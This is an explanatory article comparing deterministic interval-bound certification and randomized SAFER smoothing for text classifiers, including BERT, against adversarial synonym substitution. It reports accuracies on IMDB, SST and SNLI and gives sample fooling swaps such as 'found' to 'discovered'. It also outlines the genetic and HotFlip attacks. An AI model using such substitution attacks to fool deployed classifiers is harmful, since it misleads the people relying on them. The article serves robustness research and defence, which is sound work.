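# Randomized and deterministic certification against word substitution: certified accuracy and cost

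## What is certified, and how certified accuracy is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review. Many classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can often change the label by swapping a few words for near-synonyms that preserve the meaning, which is called adversarial word substitution. A certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that no swap within stated rules changes the label. Deterministic methods compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every allowed text at once. Randomized methods take a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text and derive the certificate from the margin of the vote. Comparing the two is easy to get wrong, mostly because published percentages refer to different attackers and sometimes to different kinds of classifier.

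### The attack

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional neural network (CNN) in the ordinary way on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. A CNN is a fairly simple architecture that processes text through a sliding window. The network correctly classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered". Other reviews required more substitutions. In one, the search for a fooling text changed 15 words, and "looked very cheesy" became "seemed supremely dorky".

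Checking every combination of substitutions is infeasible for a typical IMDB review. If each position in a text has its own list of allowed words, including the original word, the number of variants is the product of the list lengths. Forty-five words with five options each give more than 10^31 texts. Jia and colleagues counted about that many variants for the median IMDB review, and their largest count was 10^271. At a billion texts a second, checking every variant of the median review would take roughly 300 trillion years.

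If all synonyms share the same internal code, no swap can affect the model's output, but synonyms of synonyms must then share that code too. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single class. That class included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which makes the encoding of little use for judging film reviews.

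### What the attacker may change

The perturbation set of an input contains every text an attacker may produce from it, including the original. Every certificate covers only the texts in such a set, and the literature uses two families of these sets.

One family of perturbation sets lets every word change at once, but only to a word that a fixed synonym table lists for it. For a text x = x₁, …, x_L with a list S(x, i) of allowed words at each position i, the set contains every text x′ in which each x′ᵢ belongs to S(x, i). To build the lists, Jia and colleagues take at most eight neighbours per word from a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms far apart, then use a language model to discard swaps that make the text much less plausible. They compute the lists once, from the original text, whereas the attack they built on recomputed them after each swap, so repeated swaps could take a word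 far from the original.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also lets every word change, but its substitution table includes any word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word's. So even papers within this family can report certified accuracy on IMDB against attackers who choose from different sets of substitutes.

The other family lets the attacker change at most d words, where d is the substitution budget. In the strictest version, the attacker may replace those words with any others. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, argue for this version because a defender never sees the attacker's synonym table. Known attacks use lists of up to 50 synonyms per word, generate replacements with a language model during the attack, or misspell words ("fo0tba1l"). The argument is fair, but allowing any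 replacement means that d has to stay small.

A milder version limits both the number of changed words and their possible replacements. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allows up to a fixed number of synonym swaps, with synonyms from a paraphrase database. A certificate that covers swaps of every word under a synonym table also covers any limit on the number of swaps under that table. But neither a full-table certificate nor a certificate for a fixed number of arbitrary replacements implies the other, because a certificate for five arbitrary replacements doesn't cover an attacker who changes 15 words, and a full-table certificate doesn't cover even one typo.

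The units also differ. Zeng and colleagues, who randomly mask words before classifying, report their result as a number of words. They can certify more than half of the texts against any change of five words on one news dataset, and of two words on a set of film-review sentences. *MaskPure* (2024), a later defence that also masks words, calls this kind of figure median certified robustness and reports how it trades against accuracy for the older method. On the news data, masking 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a median of one word, while masking 90% gave 91.1% and a median of five. No formula converts a certificate against changing any five words into a certified accuracy under a synonym table. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews masking certificates and synonym certificates under separate headings, and any comparison of results should also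 keep them separate.

### The datasets

Four collections of text carry most of the comparison.

IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, each labeled positive or negative, according to Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page. The reviews are long, averaging 215 words according to *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022). In the main IMDB comparisons, attackers may replace every word that has substitutes listed in a table.

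SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has the same two classes, but its texts are single sentences, typically of around twenty words. Papers that use it usually limit how many words can be swapped. With the paraphrase table of Huang and colleagues, no test sentence has more than 5,136 variants within three swaps, few enough to check one by one.

AG News sorts short news items of a few dozen words into four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Zeng and colleagues allow arbitrary changes to a few words. Huang and colleagues also report AG News results, but only for single-character keyboard typos, so those results don't belong in a table about word substitution.

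Each item in SNLI, the entailment dataset, pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Attackers usually change only the hypothesis, which is about eight words long.

Having far fewer variants doesn't make short texts safer. Yang and colleagues checked BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, against every possible single swap on samples of test texts. It withstood all of them on 87% of the IMDB reviews but only 29% of the SNLI pairs. Some of that gap may come from the synonym lists rather than the model, because a loose synonym in an eight-word hypothesis can also change the right answer.

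### Clean, attacked, robust and certified accuracy

Four percentages describe how a classifier performs on labeled test inputs, each of which has a perturbation set.

- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly as written.
- Attacked accuracy is the share it labels correctly both as written and on every altered text that some particular attack tries.
- Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly on every text in the perturbation set.
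- Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which a proof method also shows that the label holds across the whole perturbation set.

Robust accuracy is the one people want, but nobody can compute it directly for large perturbation sets. An invented test set of ten reviews shows how the four accuracies differ.

| Reviews | Correct as written | Survives the attack | Correct on every variant | Correct and proved |
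|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8, 9 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |
| **Accuracy** | **90% clean** | **70% attacked** | **60% robust** | **50% certified** |

Review 6 is safe, but the proof method is too imprecise to show it. Review 7 has a variant that fools the classifier, but the attack did not try it. The classifier mislabels the original text of review 10, so that review adds nothing to any column, even if a proof exists that the wrong label never changes.

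The ordering in the bottom row is no accident. If a valid proof covers every variant of an input, the input is robust, so certified accuracy can't exceed robust accuracy. If an input is robust, no attack that stays within the perturbation set can succeed on it, so robust accuracy can't exceed attacked accuracy. This gives

certified ≤ robust ≤ attacked ≤ clean,

provided all four figures refer to the same classifier, the same perturbation set and the same test inputs. (A randomized proof carries a small chance of error, so there the first inequality holds with high probability.) Someone who ran the invented experiment would see 50% and 70% and know only that the truth lies between them. A stronger attack might bring the 70 down, and a tighter proof might bring the 50 up, with no change to the classifier at all.

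The gap between attacked and certified accuracy depends heavily on how the network was trained. Jia and colleagues attacked their IMDB networks with a genetic search, which keeps a population of 60 candidate texts and recombines them over 40 rounds. They then tried to certify the same networks by interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound for every activation through the network. For a CNN trained specifically to have tight bounds, attacked accuracy was 75.0% and certified accuracy was 74.2%, so robust accuracy on those 1,000 reviews is known to within a point. For a CNN trained on extra, randomly altered reviews, the two figures were 35.2% and 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between them.

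With small budgets, one can measure true robust accuracy by checking every variant. Huang and colleagues did this on SST with up to three changes per sentence. They trained one network on adversarial examples and attacked it with HotFlip, which picks swaps using the network's own gradients. With synonym swaps, attacked accuracy was 76.8% and exhaustive checking gave 74.6%, so the attack overestimated robust accuracy by about two points. In the same experiment with typos, where one sentence can have over 1.4 million variants, attacked accuracy was 74.9% and exhaustive checking gave 25.8%, a gap of 49 points. Perturbation sets for IMDB are far larger than either of these, which is a good reason to distrust a high attacked accuracy reported without a certificate.

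Exhaustive checking quickly becomes impractical as the number of swaps grows, though. On IMDB, Yang and colleagues found that BERT was robust to every choice of two word swaps on 74% of sampled reviews and to every choice of three on 62%. With three swaps, confirming that BERT was robust on a review took nearly two hours on average, and they report no results for four.

The lower bound can also be loose. As Yang and colleagues point out, interval methods work in the continuous space of word vectors, where a point that fools the network may correspond to no real word. Such a point blocks the proof even though no attacker could use it. Randomized methods are loose for a different reason. They use only the vote split, so they have to allow for the least favourable classifier that could have produced it. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a fragile classifier or a weak proof method,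 and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

Certified accuracy can also make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier that labeled every review positive would be perfectly robust, and its certified accuracy would equal the share of positive reviews. Clean accuracy should therefore be reported alongside certified accuracy. Training for certification lowered the clean accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN from 89% to 81%.

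A subtler problem is that a network can learn to rely on words the attacker isn't allowed to change. Jia and colleagues note that this would be a legitimate way to score well but would do little for robustness. Words missing from the vocabulary behind their synonym table have no substitutes, so they deleted all such words from the reviews before classification. Many unchangeable words still remain, because nearly half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary have no listed substitute.

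Small differences between papers also deserve some caution, because a certified accuracy near 74% on 1,000 test reviews has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points from the choice of reviews alone.

### Which classifier the certificate covers

Deterministic methods certify the network itself, usually after training that makes its bounds tight. Randomized smoothing certifies a new classifier built from an ordinary model, called the base classifier. The new classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often on randomly altered copies of the text.

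Ye and colleagues report that ordinary BERT has 91% accuracy on clean IMDB reviews and 20.1% under a published attack, and that their smoothed classifier built on BERT reaches 87.35% certified accuracy. They conclude that the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack must be at least 87.35%. That follows if the attack draws its words from the table they certified against and one accepts the small chance of sampling error. But 20.1% and 87.35% describe two different classifiers, so they don't bracket the robust accuracy of either one, and the certificate does not apply to the answer BERT gives when run once on the raw review.

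## The case for deterministic certification: bounding every substitution at once

Jia and colleagues at Stanford and Huang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced deterministic certificates for text classification at the same conference in November 2019. Both groups distrusted defences that researchers had tested only by attacking them. Adding altered texts to the training data, as Jia and colleagues tried with four random variants of each review, covers only a tiny part of the perturbation set. Huang and colleagues present formal verification, which proves that a program meets a stated specification, as a way to escape the race between attackers and defenders.

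Apart from rounding error, a deterministic certificate holds without exception for the exact network that users query. Because the calculation draws no random samples, anyone who repeats it gets the same answer.

Computing the certificate is the hard part. Exact verifiers use a constraint solver to find the true worst case, but they scale poorly to large networks. IBP, which both groups took from computer vision, computes a bound on the worst case instead. The bound may be too pessimistic, but it takes little more computation than running the network twice. It can therefore be computed at every training step, and most of the method's success comes from using it in training.

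### Carrying intervals through a network

A network reads each word as a word vector, a list of numbers that represents the word. IBP first finds, for each position in the text and each coordinate of the vector, the smallest and largest value among the allowed words. Writing φ(w)ⱼ for coordinate j of the vector of word w, the bounds at position i are

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i).

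These intervals describe the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of every allowed word. A 200-word review with 300 coordinates per word needs 60,000 intervals, however many variants it has. The box suits an attacker who may change every word, because each position varies independently. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) lists the need for a box as a limitation of IBP. Inserting or deleting a word shifts all the later positions, and intervals attached to fixed positions don't describe that.

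The method then computes an interval for every activation from the intervals in the previous layer, using a separate rule for each kind of operation.

An affine operation multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant, z = a·x + b. Most of the arithmetic in a network has this form. If each input interval has centre c and radius r (half its width), the output interval has centre a·c + b and radius |a|·r, where |a| contains the absolute values of the weights. The signs don't affect the radius because each input can move either way within its interval, so in the worst case all the inputs shift the output in the same direction and their weighted radii add up.

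Many activation functions, including ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), never decrease as their input grows. Applying such a function to the two ends of an interval therefore gives the two ends of the output interval. For example, ReLU turns the interval from −1 to 3 into the interval from 0 to 3.

Some networks also multiply two activations. LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry a state forward, do this in their gates, and attention layers do it when they score how relevant one word is to another. Jia and colleagues worked out how to bound these products. The extremes of a product always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so one computes four products and keeps the smallest and the largest. If one activation lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8. For a sum of products,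 such as an attention score, one adds the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together.

Attention layers then turn scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights sum to one. A word's weight is largest when its own score is at its upper bound and all the other scores are at their lower bounds, and smallest in the reverse case. With two words whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

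The last layer produces logits, which are raw scores for the labels. With one logit per label, the certificate holds if the lower bound for the correct label is above the upper bound for every other label. A two-label classifier often has a single logit whose sign decides the label, so the certificate holds if both bounds on that logit are on the correct side of zero.

This works because the input box contains every allowed text, and each rule gives an interval that contains every value its inputs can produce. The final interval therefore contains every output the attacker could cause. It may also contain other outputs, so a failed test does not show that the network is unsafe.

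### A worked example

Take the text "great film", where the attacker may replace "great" with "fine" and "film" with "movie". Suppose the word vectors are

great = (3, 1), fine = (2, 2), film = (1, 0), movie = (0, 1).

The first word's box runs from 2 to 3 in one coordinate and from 1 to 2 in the other. The second word's box runs from 0 to 1 in both. Together they form a four-coordinate box for the text, with centre (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.5 in every coordinate.

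Two possible networks each have a single linear layer that labels the text positive if its score is above zero. Layer A has weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and constant 2. Its score interval has centre 2.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 3 and radius 4 × 0.5 = 2, so it runs from 1 to 5. Layer B has weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and constant −4. Its interval has centre 1 and radius 2, so it runs from −1 to 3.

| Text | Score under layer A | Score under layer B |
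|---|---|---|
| great film | 5 | 1 |
| fine film | 3 | 1 |
| great movie | 3 | 1 |
| fine movie | 1 | 1 |
| **IBP interval** | **1 to 5** | **−1 to 3** |

IBP certifies layer A, and its bounds are exact, so the lower bound of 1 is the lowest score that substitutions can produce. Layer B is safer, since no substitution changes its score, but IBP can't certify it. The lower bound of −1 comes from the point (2, 1) in the first box and (0, 0) in the second, and no word has either vector. In layer B, whenever one coordinate falls, the other rises by the same amount, but a box bounds each coordinate separately and so includes points where this doesn't hold.

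Interval bounds lose more of these links in deeper networks, and each new layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. For example, if one activation equals x and another equals −x, their sum is always zero. But if x lies between 0 and 1, the two intervals are 0 to 1 and −1 to 0, and adding them gives −1 to 1. Similarly, in the softmax example, the bounds allow both words a weight of 0.73 at once, even though the weights must sum to one.

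### A tighter shape for a small budget

Huang and colleagues studied an attacker who may swap at most d words. A box is a poor description of this attacker because it also contains texts in which every word has changed.

Huang and colleagues' alternative starts with the case of one substitution, d = 1. It treats the original text and each of the M texts that differ from it by one substitution as whole points. The convex hull of these points (the smallest region without dents that contains them all) covers this case. Huang and colleagues call the hull a simplex, the many-dimensional relative of a triangle.

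For larger budgets the number of texts grows too fast to list, so they stretch this region instead. If x is the original text and p a text with one swap, they replace the corner p with

x + d × (p − x).

The stretched region contains every text with up to d swaps. A single swap moves the original text x to a point p, and the matching stretched corner lies d times as far from x in the same direction. Making d swaps moves x by the sum of their separate movements, which equals the average of d movements that are each d times as long. The altered text is therefore the average of d stretched corners. If a text has fewer than d swaps, x takes the place of each missing corner in the average.

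The method runs each corner through the first layer and uses the smallest and largest values of each activation as its bounds. From the second layer on, it is ordinary interval bound propagation (IBP).

In the example above, suppose the attacker may change only one word. The corners of the simplex are "great film", "fine film" and "great movie". Under layer A they score 5, 3 and 3, so the simplex gives an interval from 3 to 5, while the box gave 1 to 5. Under layer B all three corners score 1, so the certificate succeeds. Unlike the box, the simplex keeps the link between coordinates, at least through the first layer.

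The saving grows with the length of the text. Suppose each word in a 20-word sentence has a synonym that lowers the same first-layer activation by 1, and an attacker can make three swaps. The simplex allows a drop of 3 and the box allows 20. The saving is smaller in the network that Huang and colleagues used for word swaps. Its only convolutional layer processes five words at a time, so within one window the simplex allows a drop of 3 and the box allows 5. Later layers then combine the windows as if each could be at its worst simultaneously, which in effect gives the attacker three swaps per window. With a budget of six, the stretched simplex would allow a drop of 6 in a five-word window, more than the box allows.

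### Training the network to be provable

IBP gives poor bounds on ordinary networks. Certified training deals with this by changing the network. For each training text, IBP computes an upper bound on the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, over the whole perturbation set. Jia and colleagues minimize a mixture of the ordinary loss and this bound:

(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss.

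The weight κ rises during training, to 0.8 for their IMDB networks and 0.5 for SNLI. Every interval rule is a simple function of the network's weights, so the usual gradient methods can minimize the mixture directly. Huang and colleagues similarly set the correct label's logit to its lower bound and all the others to their upper bounds, compute the loss from these logits, and raise its share of the mixture from 0 to 0.75.

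Training tends to be harder when it starts with full-sized boxes, so Jia and colleagues widened them gradually. A factor ε shrinks each box towards the original word's vector. The box grows from a single point at ε = 0, where training is ordinary, to its full size at ε = 1. They raised ε steadily over 40 passes through the data for the CNN and the bag-of-words network, which averages the word vectors.

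They tested this schedule on 1,000 IMDB development reviews. Using full-sized boxes from the start cut the CNN's certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6%, and the bag-of-words network's from 68.8% to 46.6%. But when they held both ε and κ at their final values throughout, the bag-of-words network reached 66.3%, nearly matching the full schedule. Holding κ fixed but widening the boxes gradually did slightly better than the full schedule for all three IMDB architectures. Gradual widening seems to matter mainly when κ is also rising.

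Certified accuracy also depends on the word vectors. Jia and colleagues start from GloVe, a published set of 300-dimensional vectors, and pass each vector through a small learned layer before computing the box. Training can then rotate and rescale the vectors so that a word's synonyms fill their box well. Without the learned layer, or with the box computed before it, no CNN got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set.

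Jia and colleagues measured the average width of each word's box relative to how much the coordinates vary across the vocabulary. By this measure, the learned layer narrowed the box for 78.2% of words with synonyms in the certified CNN, compared with 54.5% in a normally trained CNN, which is close to chance.

Huang and colleagues kept their word vectors fixed but also tried a set that earlier researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. With these vectors, IBP verified many more sentences even for a normally trained network, with gains of up to 33.2% when one swap was allowed, though clean accuracy fell slightly. A good part of IBP's difficulty with text therefore comes from the input vectors.

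### Results on IMDB and SNLI

Jia and colleagues compared three training methods by evaluating models on 1,000 IMDB test reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. Each cell below gives accuracy under their genetic attack, followed by IBP-certified accuracy, in percent. The decomposable attention network compares the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis.

| Network | Normal training | Training with random variants | Certified training |
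|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

(The abstract on the publisher's web page for Jia and colleagues gives 12% and 41% for the best attacked accuracy on IMDB without certified training. The published paper gives 8% and 35%, in line with the CNN figures above.)

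For the IMDB CNN, certified training raised certified accuracy from 0.1% to 74.2% by making the network far more robust and the bounds much tighter. The attack had reduced the normally trained CNN's accuracy to 7.9%, so tighter bounds alone could not explain the gain.

The attention network on SNLI separates the two effects better. Trained with random variants, it kept 70.8% accuracy under attack, close to the 73.7% of its certified counterpart, but IBP could certify only 1.4%. The attack may have missed harmful substitutions, or the bounds may have been too loose. Either way, IBP is close to useless on a network that wasn't trained for it, so the owner has to train one for certification rather than use an existing network.

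Data augmentation did much better on SNLI than on IMDB, presumably because a short hypothesis has far fewer variants. Jia and colleagues also tried up to 64 random variants per training review on IMDB, which helped somewhat, but the CNN never approached the accuracy under attack that certified training gave. Training on random variants left the network open to attacks that change many words at once. After certified training, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed.

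The certified CNN's remaining failures were mostly on reviews it had classified with low confidence before the attack. Among reviews that it classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly afterward, it had originally given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained network. This is useful in practice because low confidence gives some warning.

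LSTMs did worst on IMDB. They process a review through a long chain of steps, and the bounds can loosen at each one. IBP can still certify a network that has to remember an earlier word. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM on an invented task, deciding whether the first and last words of a sequence match when an attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. The training sequences had at most ten words, however, so the result is weak evidence about film reviews.

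### Results on SST

Huang and colleagues' exhaustive checks on SST covered four kinds of training. These are the figures for up to three synonym swaps per sentence.

| Training | Clean | Under HotFlip attack | Every variant checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Random variants | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial examples | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Certified (IBP) | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

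The 76.5% comes from exhaustive checking, so IBP's own certified accuracy is at most that.

Certified training produced the most robust network here, but its robust accuracy was only 1.9 points higher than that of adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower. The test set has 1,821 sentences, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about one point. Someone who cared only about accuracy under three synonym swaps could reasonably choose adversarial training and check every variant of each sentence.

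The case for certified training is much stronger when the attacker has more options. In the same paper's experiment with three typos per sentence, the certified network classified every variant correctly for 73.1% of sentences, compared with 25.8% for the adversarially trained network. Word substitution in a long review also gives the attacker many options.

Exhaustive checking also found failures that HotFlip had missed. One network changed its prediction for a sentence about a "romp that hollywood too rarely provides" when "gives" replaced "provides". Another prediction changed when "aloud" replaced "loudly" in a sentence about a film that "fails loudly in execution". "Aloud" isn't really a synonym for "loudly", so the paraphrase table allowed at least one poor substitution.

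### The price in clean accuracy

In these experiments, every certified network with a reported comparison lost some accuracy on unaltered text. The IMDB CNN fell from 89% to 81%, and Jia and colleagues' bag-of-words network fell from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The eight-point loss on IMDB is a serious drawback if attacks are rare, because mistakes on ordinary reviews rise from about one in nine to nearly one in five.

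The loss of accuracy doesn't look like overfitting. The certified CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, which is lower than the normal CNN's accuracy on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the perturbations may act as noise, and that better optimization or tighter bounds might recover some of the accuracy.

Later theory suggests that the bounds themselves can limit accuracy. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) analysed networks made only of linear layers. At the start of training, IBP bounds on these networks get looser as width and depth grow, and IBP training then tightens them. They also derived the conditions the weights must meet for the bounds to be exact, and found that these restrict the network severely. Layer B in the worked example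 was safe because its inputs cancelled, but its IBP bound was loose, so certified training would push the network away from it. If the best classifier for film reviews depends on many cancellations like this, certified training will produce a worse one.

Mao and colleagues note that, surprisingly, methods using plain IBP had consistently beaten methods using more precise bounds. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, compares how tight the IBP bounds are across networks from several training methods. In one of its settings, the networks with higher certified accuracy consistently had looser IBP bounds. Networks with similarly tight bounds could also differ a lot in certified accuracy. So very tight intervals are not necessary for a good certificate, provided the final verifier is more precise than IBP. Both works study image classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ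 for word substitution.

Other deterministic methods for text limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) does this with growth bound matrices. A successor, *S-GBT* (2026), also limits how much the network's gradients vary as the input changes, and reports 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than the earlier method. Jia and colleagues did not use that dataset, so this figure can't be compared with their 74.2%.

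*Bridging Robustness and Generalization* also raises Zeng and colleagues' objection that defenders don't know the attacker's synonyms. Jia and colleagues did train against a somewhat larger set of synonyms than they tested on, by leaving out the language-model filter during training. The objection applies equally to randomized methods that rely on a synonym table, so it doesn't favour either approach.

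Depth is a particular problem for intervals. Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT and reported "N.A." because the intervals were too loose to use. Ye and colleagues also considered the earlier certified methods inapplicable to BERT, and designed their randomized method to work without knowledge of the network's internal structure.

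## The case for randomized certification: voting over randomly altered texts

SAFER, the randomized method of Ye and colleagues, needs only the labels a model returns for randomly altered copies of a text. It therefore works on BERT and should work on any later classifier that takes text and returns a label.

Randomized certification also works on models that don't take whole words as input. The first IBP methods for text start from one vector per word, but BERT splits many words into smaller pieces. A synonym may have more pieces than the word it replaces, which shifts everything after it. SAFER swaps words in the raw text before the model splits them, so the shift doesn't matter. Ye and colleagues used the same procedure on a network that takes individual characters as input.

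### How the vote works

SAFER gives every word a neighbour set of at most K words, including the word itself. To make a random copy of a text, it independently replaces each word with a member of that word's neighbour set, chosen uniformly at random. The base classifier then labels the copy. A label's vote share is the probability that a random copy receives that label.

The neighbour set is separate from the attacker's synonym list. It supplies the random replacements, and it can also include synonyms of synonyms.

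A long review has too many possible copies to run them all, so in practice one estimates the vote shares from a random sample, which adds a small chance of error. The argument is easier to follow with exact vote shares.

### From overlap to a certificate

When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the random replacements come from the synonym's neighbour set instead of the original word's. The two sets usually share many words, so many of the randomly altered copies stay the same.

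Suppose a text has two changeable words, each with a neighbour set of ten words, and each set shares nine words with the neighbour set of the synonym the attacker would choose. The original text has 10 × 10 = 100 equally likely copies, and so does the text with both words swapped. The two texts share 9 × 9 = 81 copies.

Suppose the base classifier labels 90 of the original text's 100 copies positive. The 81 shared copies keep their labels because their text is identical. In the worst case, the other 19 copies were all labeled positive and the 19 new ones are all labeled negative. The altered text still gets at least 90 − 19 = 71 positive votes, a majority, so its label can't change. With only 65 positive votes for the original text, the same calculation leaves 46, which is not a majority, and the certificate fails.

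The general rule has the same structure. For each word, the overlap is the fraction of its neighbour set that it shares with a synonym's neighbour set, taking the synonym with the smallest fraction. The shift bound is

q = 1 − (the product of the overlaps of all the words the attacker may change).

If the attacker can change at most d words, the product uses the d smallest overlaps. No substitution in the perturbation set can change any label's vote share by more than q. The proof requires a word and its synonyms to have neighbour sets of equal size, so that each shared copy is equally likely before and after the substitution.

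At worst, the leading label loses q and the runner-up gains q. The certificate therefore holds if the leader's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2q. With two classes, the runner-up has whatever the leader doesn't, and the condition becomes

p − q > 1/2,

where p is the leader's vote share. With more classes, the margin rule can certify more than this simple condition. If the leader has 70% of the votes and three other labels have 10% each, the margin rule works for any q below 0.3, while p − q > 1/2 requires q to be below 0.2.

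The shift bound q depends only on the text, the synonym table and the neighbour sets, so one can compute it before choosing a classifier, and adding layers to the model can't loosen it. The model affects only the votes. When Ye and colleagues replaced their CNN with BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB rose from 81.16% to 87.35% with the same proof.

The argument also applies outside text. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) set it out for many kinds of random noise in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. They sort the possible noisy copies by how much more likely each is under the original input than under the altered one. They then find the classifier that matches the observed vote share and loses the most votes when the input is altered. SAFER is a simple case because each copy is either equally likely under both texts or possible under only one of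 them.

### Why SAFER can certify long reviews

Because the overlaps multiply, small differences between neighbour sets add up quickly. Suppose every changeable word has an overlap of 0.95, so that five words in a neighbour set of 100 differ. With ten changeable words, q is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, so the leading label needs more than 90% of the votes to be certified. With thirteen, it needs nearly 99%. With twenty, q is about 0.64, and no vote can be certified, because even a unanimous vote might fall to 36%.

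These numbers look too low for IMDB reviews, which average more than 200 words. Even an overlap of 0.99, where one word in a hundred differs, would allow only 68 changeable words.

SAFER avoids this by the way it builds neighbour sets. Two words belong to the same cluster if a chain of synonyms connects them. In a cluster of K or fewer words, each word's neighbour set is the whole cluster. In a larger cluster, it is the K members whose vectors are most similar to the word's own.

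In a small cluster, a word and all its synonyms have the same neighbour set, so their overlap is 1. Swapping one for another gives the same random copies with the same probabilities, so the vote shares don't change, and q stays at zero however many such swaps an attacker makes. Only words in clusters larger than K reduce the margin, so a long review can be certified if it has few of them or if their overlaps are very high. The construction also meets the equal-size requirement, because synonyms always belong to the same cluster.

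For small clusters, this has much the same effect as giving all synonyms one internal code, because the smoothed classifier's output doesn't depend on which member the writer or attacker used. Merging entire clusters failed for Jia and colleagues because one cluster included both "good" and "terrible". SAFER doesn't have to merge a cluster that large because each word keeps its own K nearest members, but this makes the overlap less than 1.

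### Choosing the size of the neighbour sets

Ye and colleagues tested five values of K on IMDB with a CNN as the base classifier. The last column gives certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Share of correct reviews certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 74% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 87% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 92% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 94% |
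| 1000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 96% |

At K = 20, the smoothed classifier is accurate, but SAFER can't certify a quarter of its correct answers. Many clusters have more than 20 members, so more words have overlaps below 1 and q is often too large. Raising K to 100 brings more clusters under the limit and adds more than 15 points of certified accuracy, while clean accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

When K is too large, the random copies lose much of the original review's meaning. With K = 1000, a word in a large cluster can turn into one many synonyms away. The smoothed classifier then gets a third of the reviews wrong, although SAFER certifies nearly all the reviews that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy therefore peaks at an intermediate K. K = 100 and K = 250 differ by only about one point on 1,250 test reviews, so the exact peak is uncertain.

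An ordinary classifier may perform badly on reviews with most of their words randomly replaced, because its training data rarely includes such text. Ye and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on random copies drawn the same way as those used for the vote. With BERT, they leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only the top layer.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, criticize SAFER for giving every neighbour the same chance of being drawn, since some synonyms are much closer than others. Their method draws close synonyms more often. The equal chances don't weaken SAFER's guarantee, because they describe the noise the defender adds, not how the attacker picks words. But SAFER probably loses votes because distant neighbours appear as often as close ones. Ye and colleagues themselves call their neighbour sets heuristic and possibly not optimal.

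### What the votes alone can prove

Ye and colleagues also prove a tightness theorem. For any vote shares of the top two labels and any shift bound q, some classifier has exactly those shares on the original text and shifts by the full q on some altered text. The top label's share falls by q and the runner-up's rises by q, unless one of them reaches 0 or 1 first. The vote shares alone can't rule out this classifier, so no valid certificate based only on them can use a smaller q.

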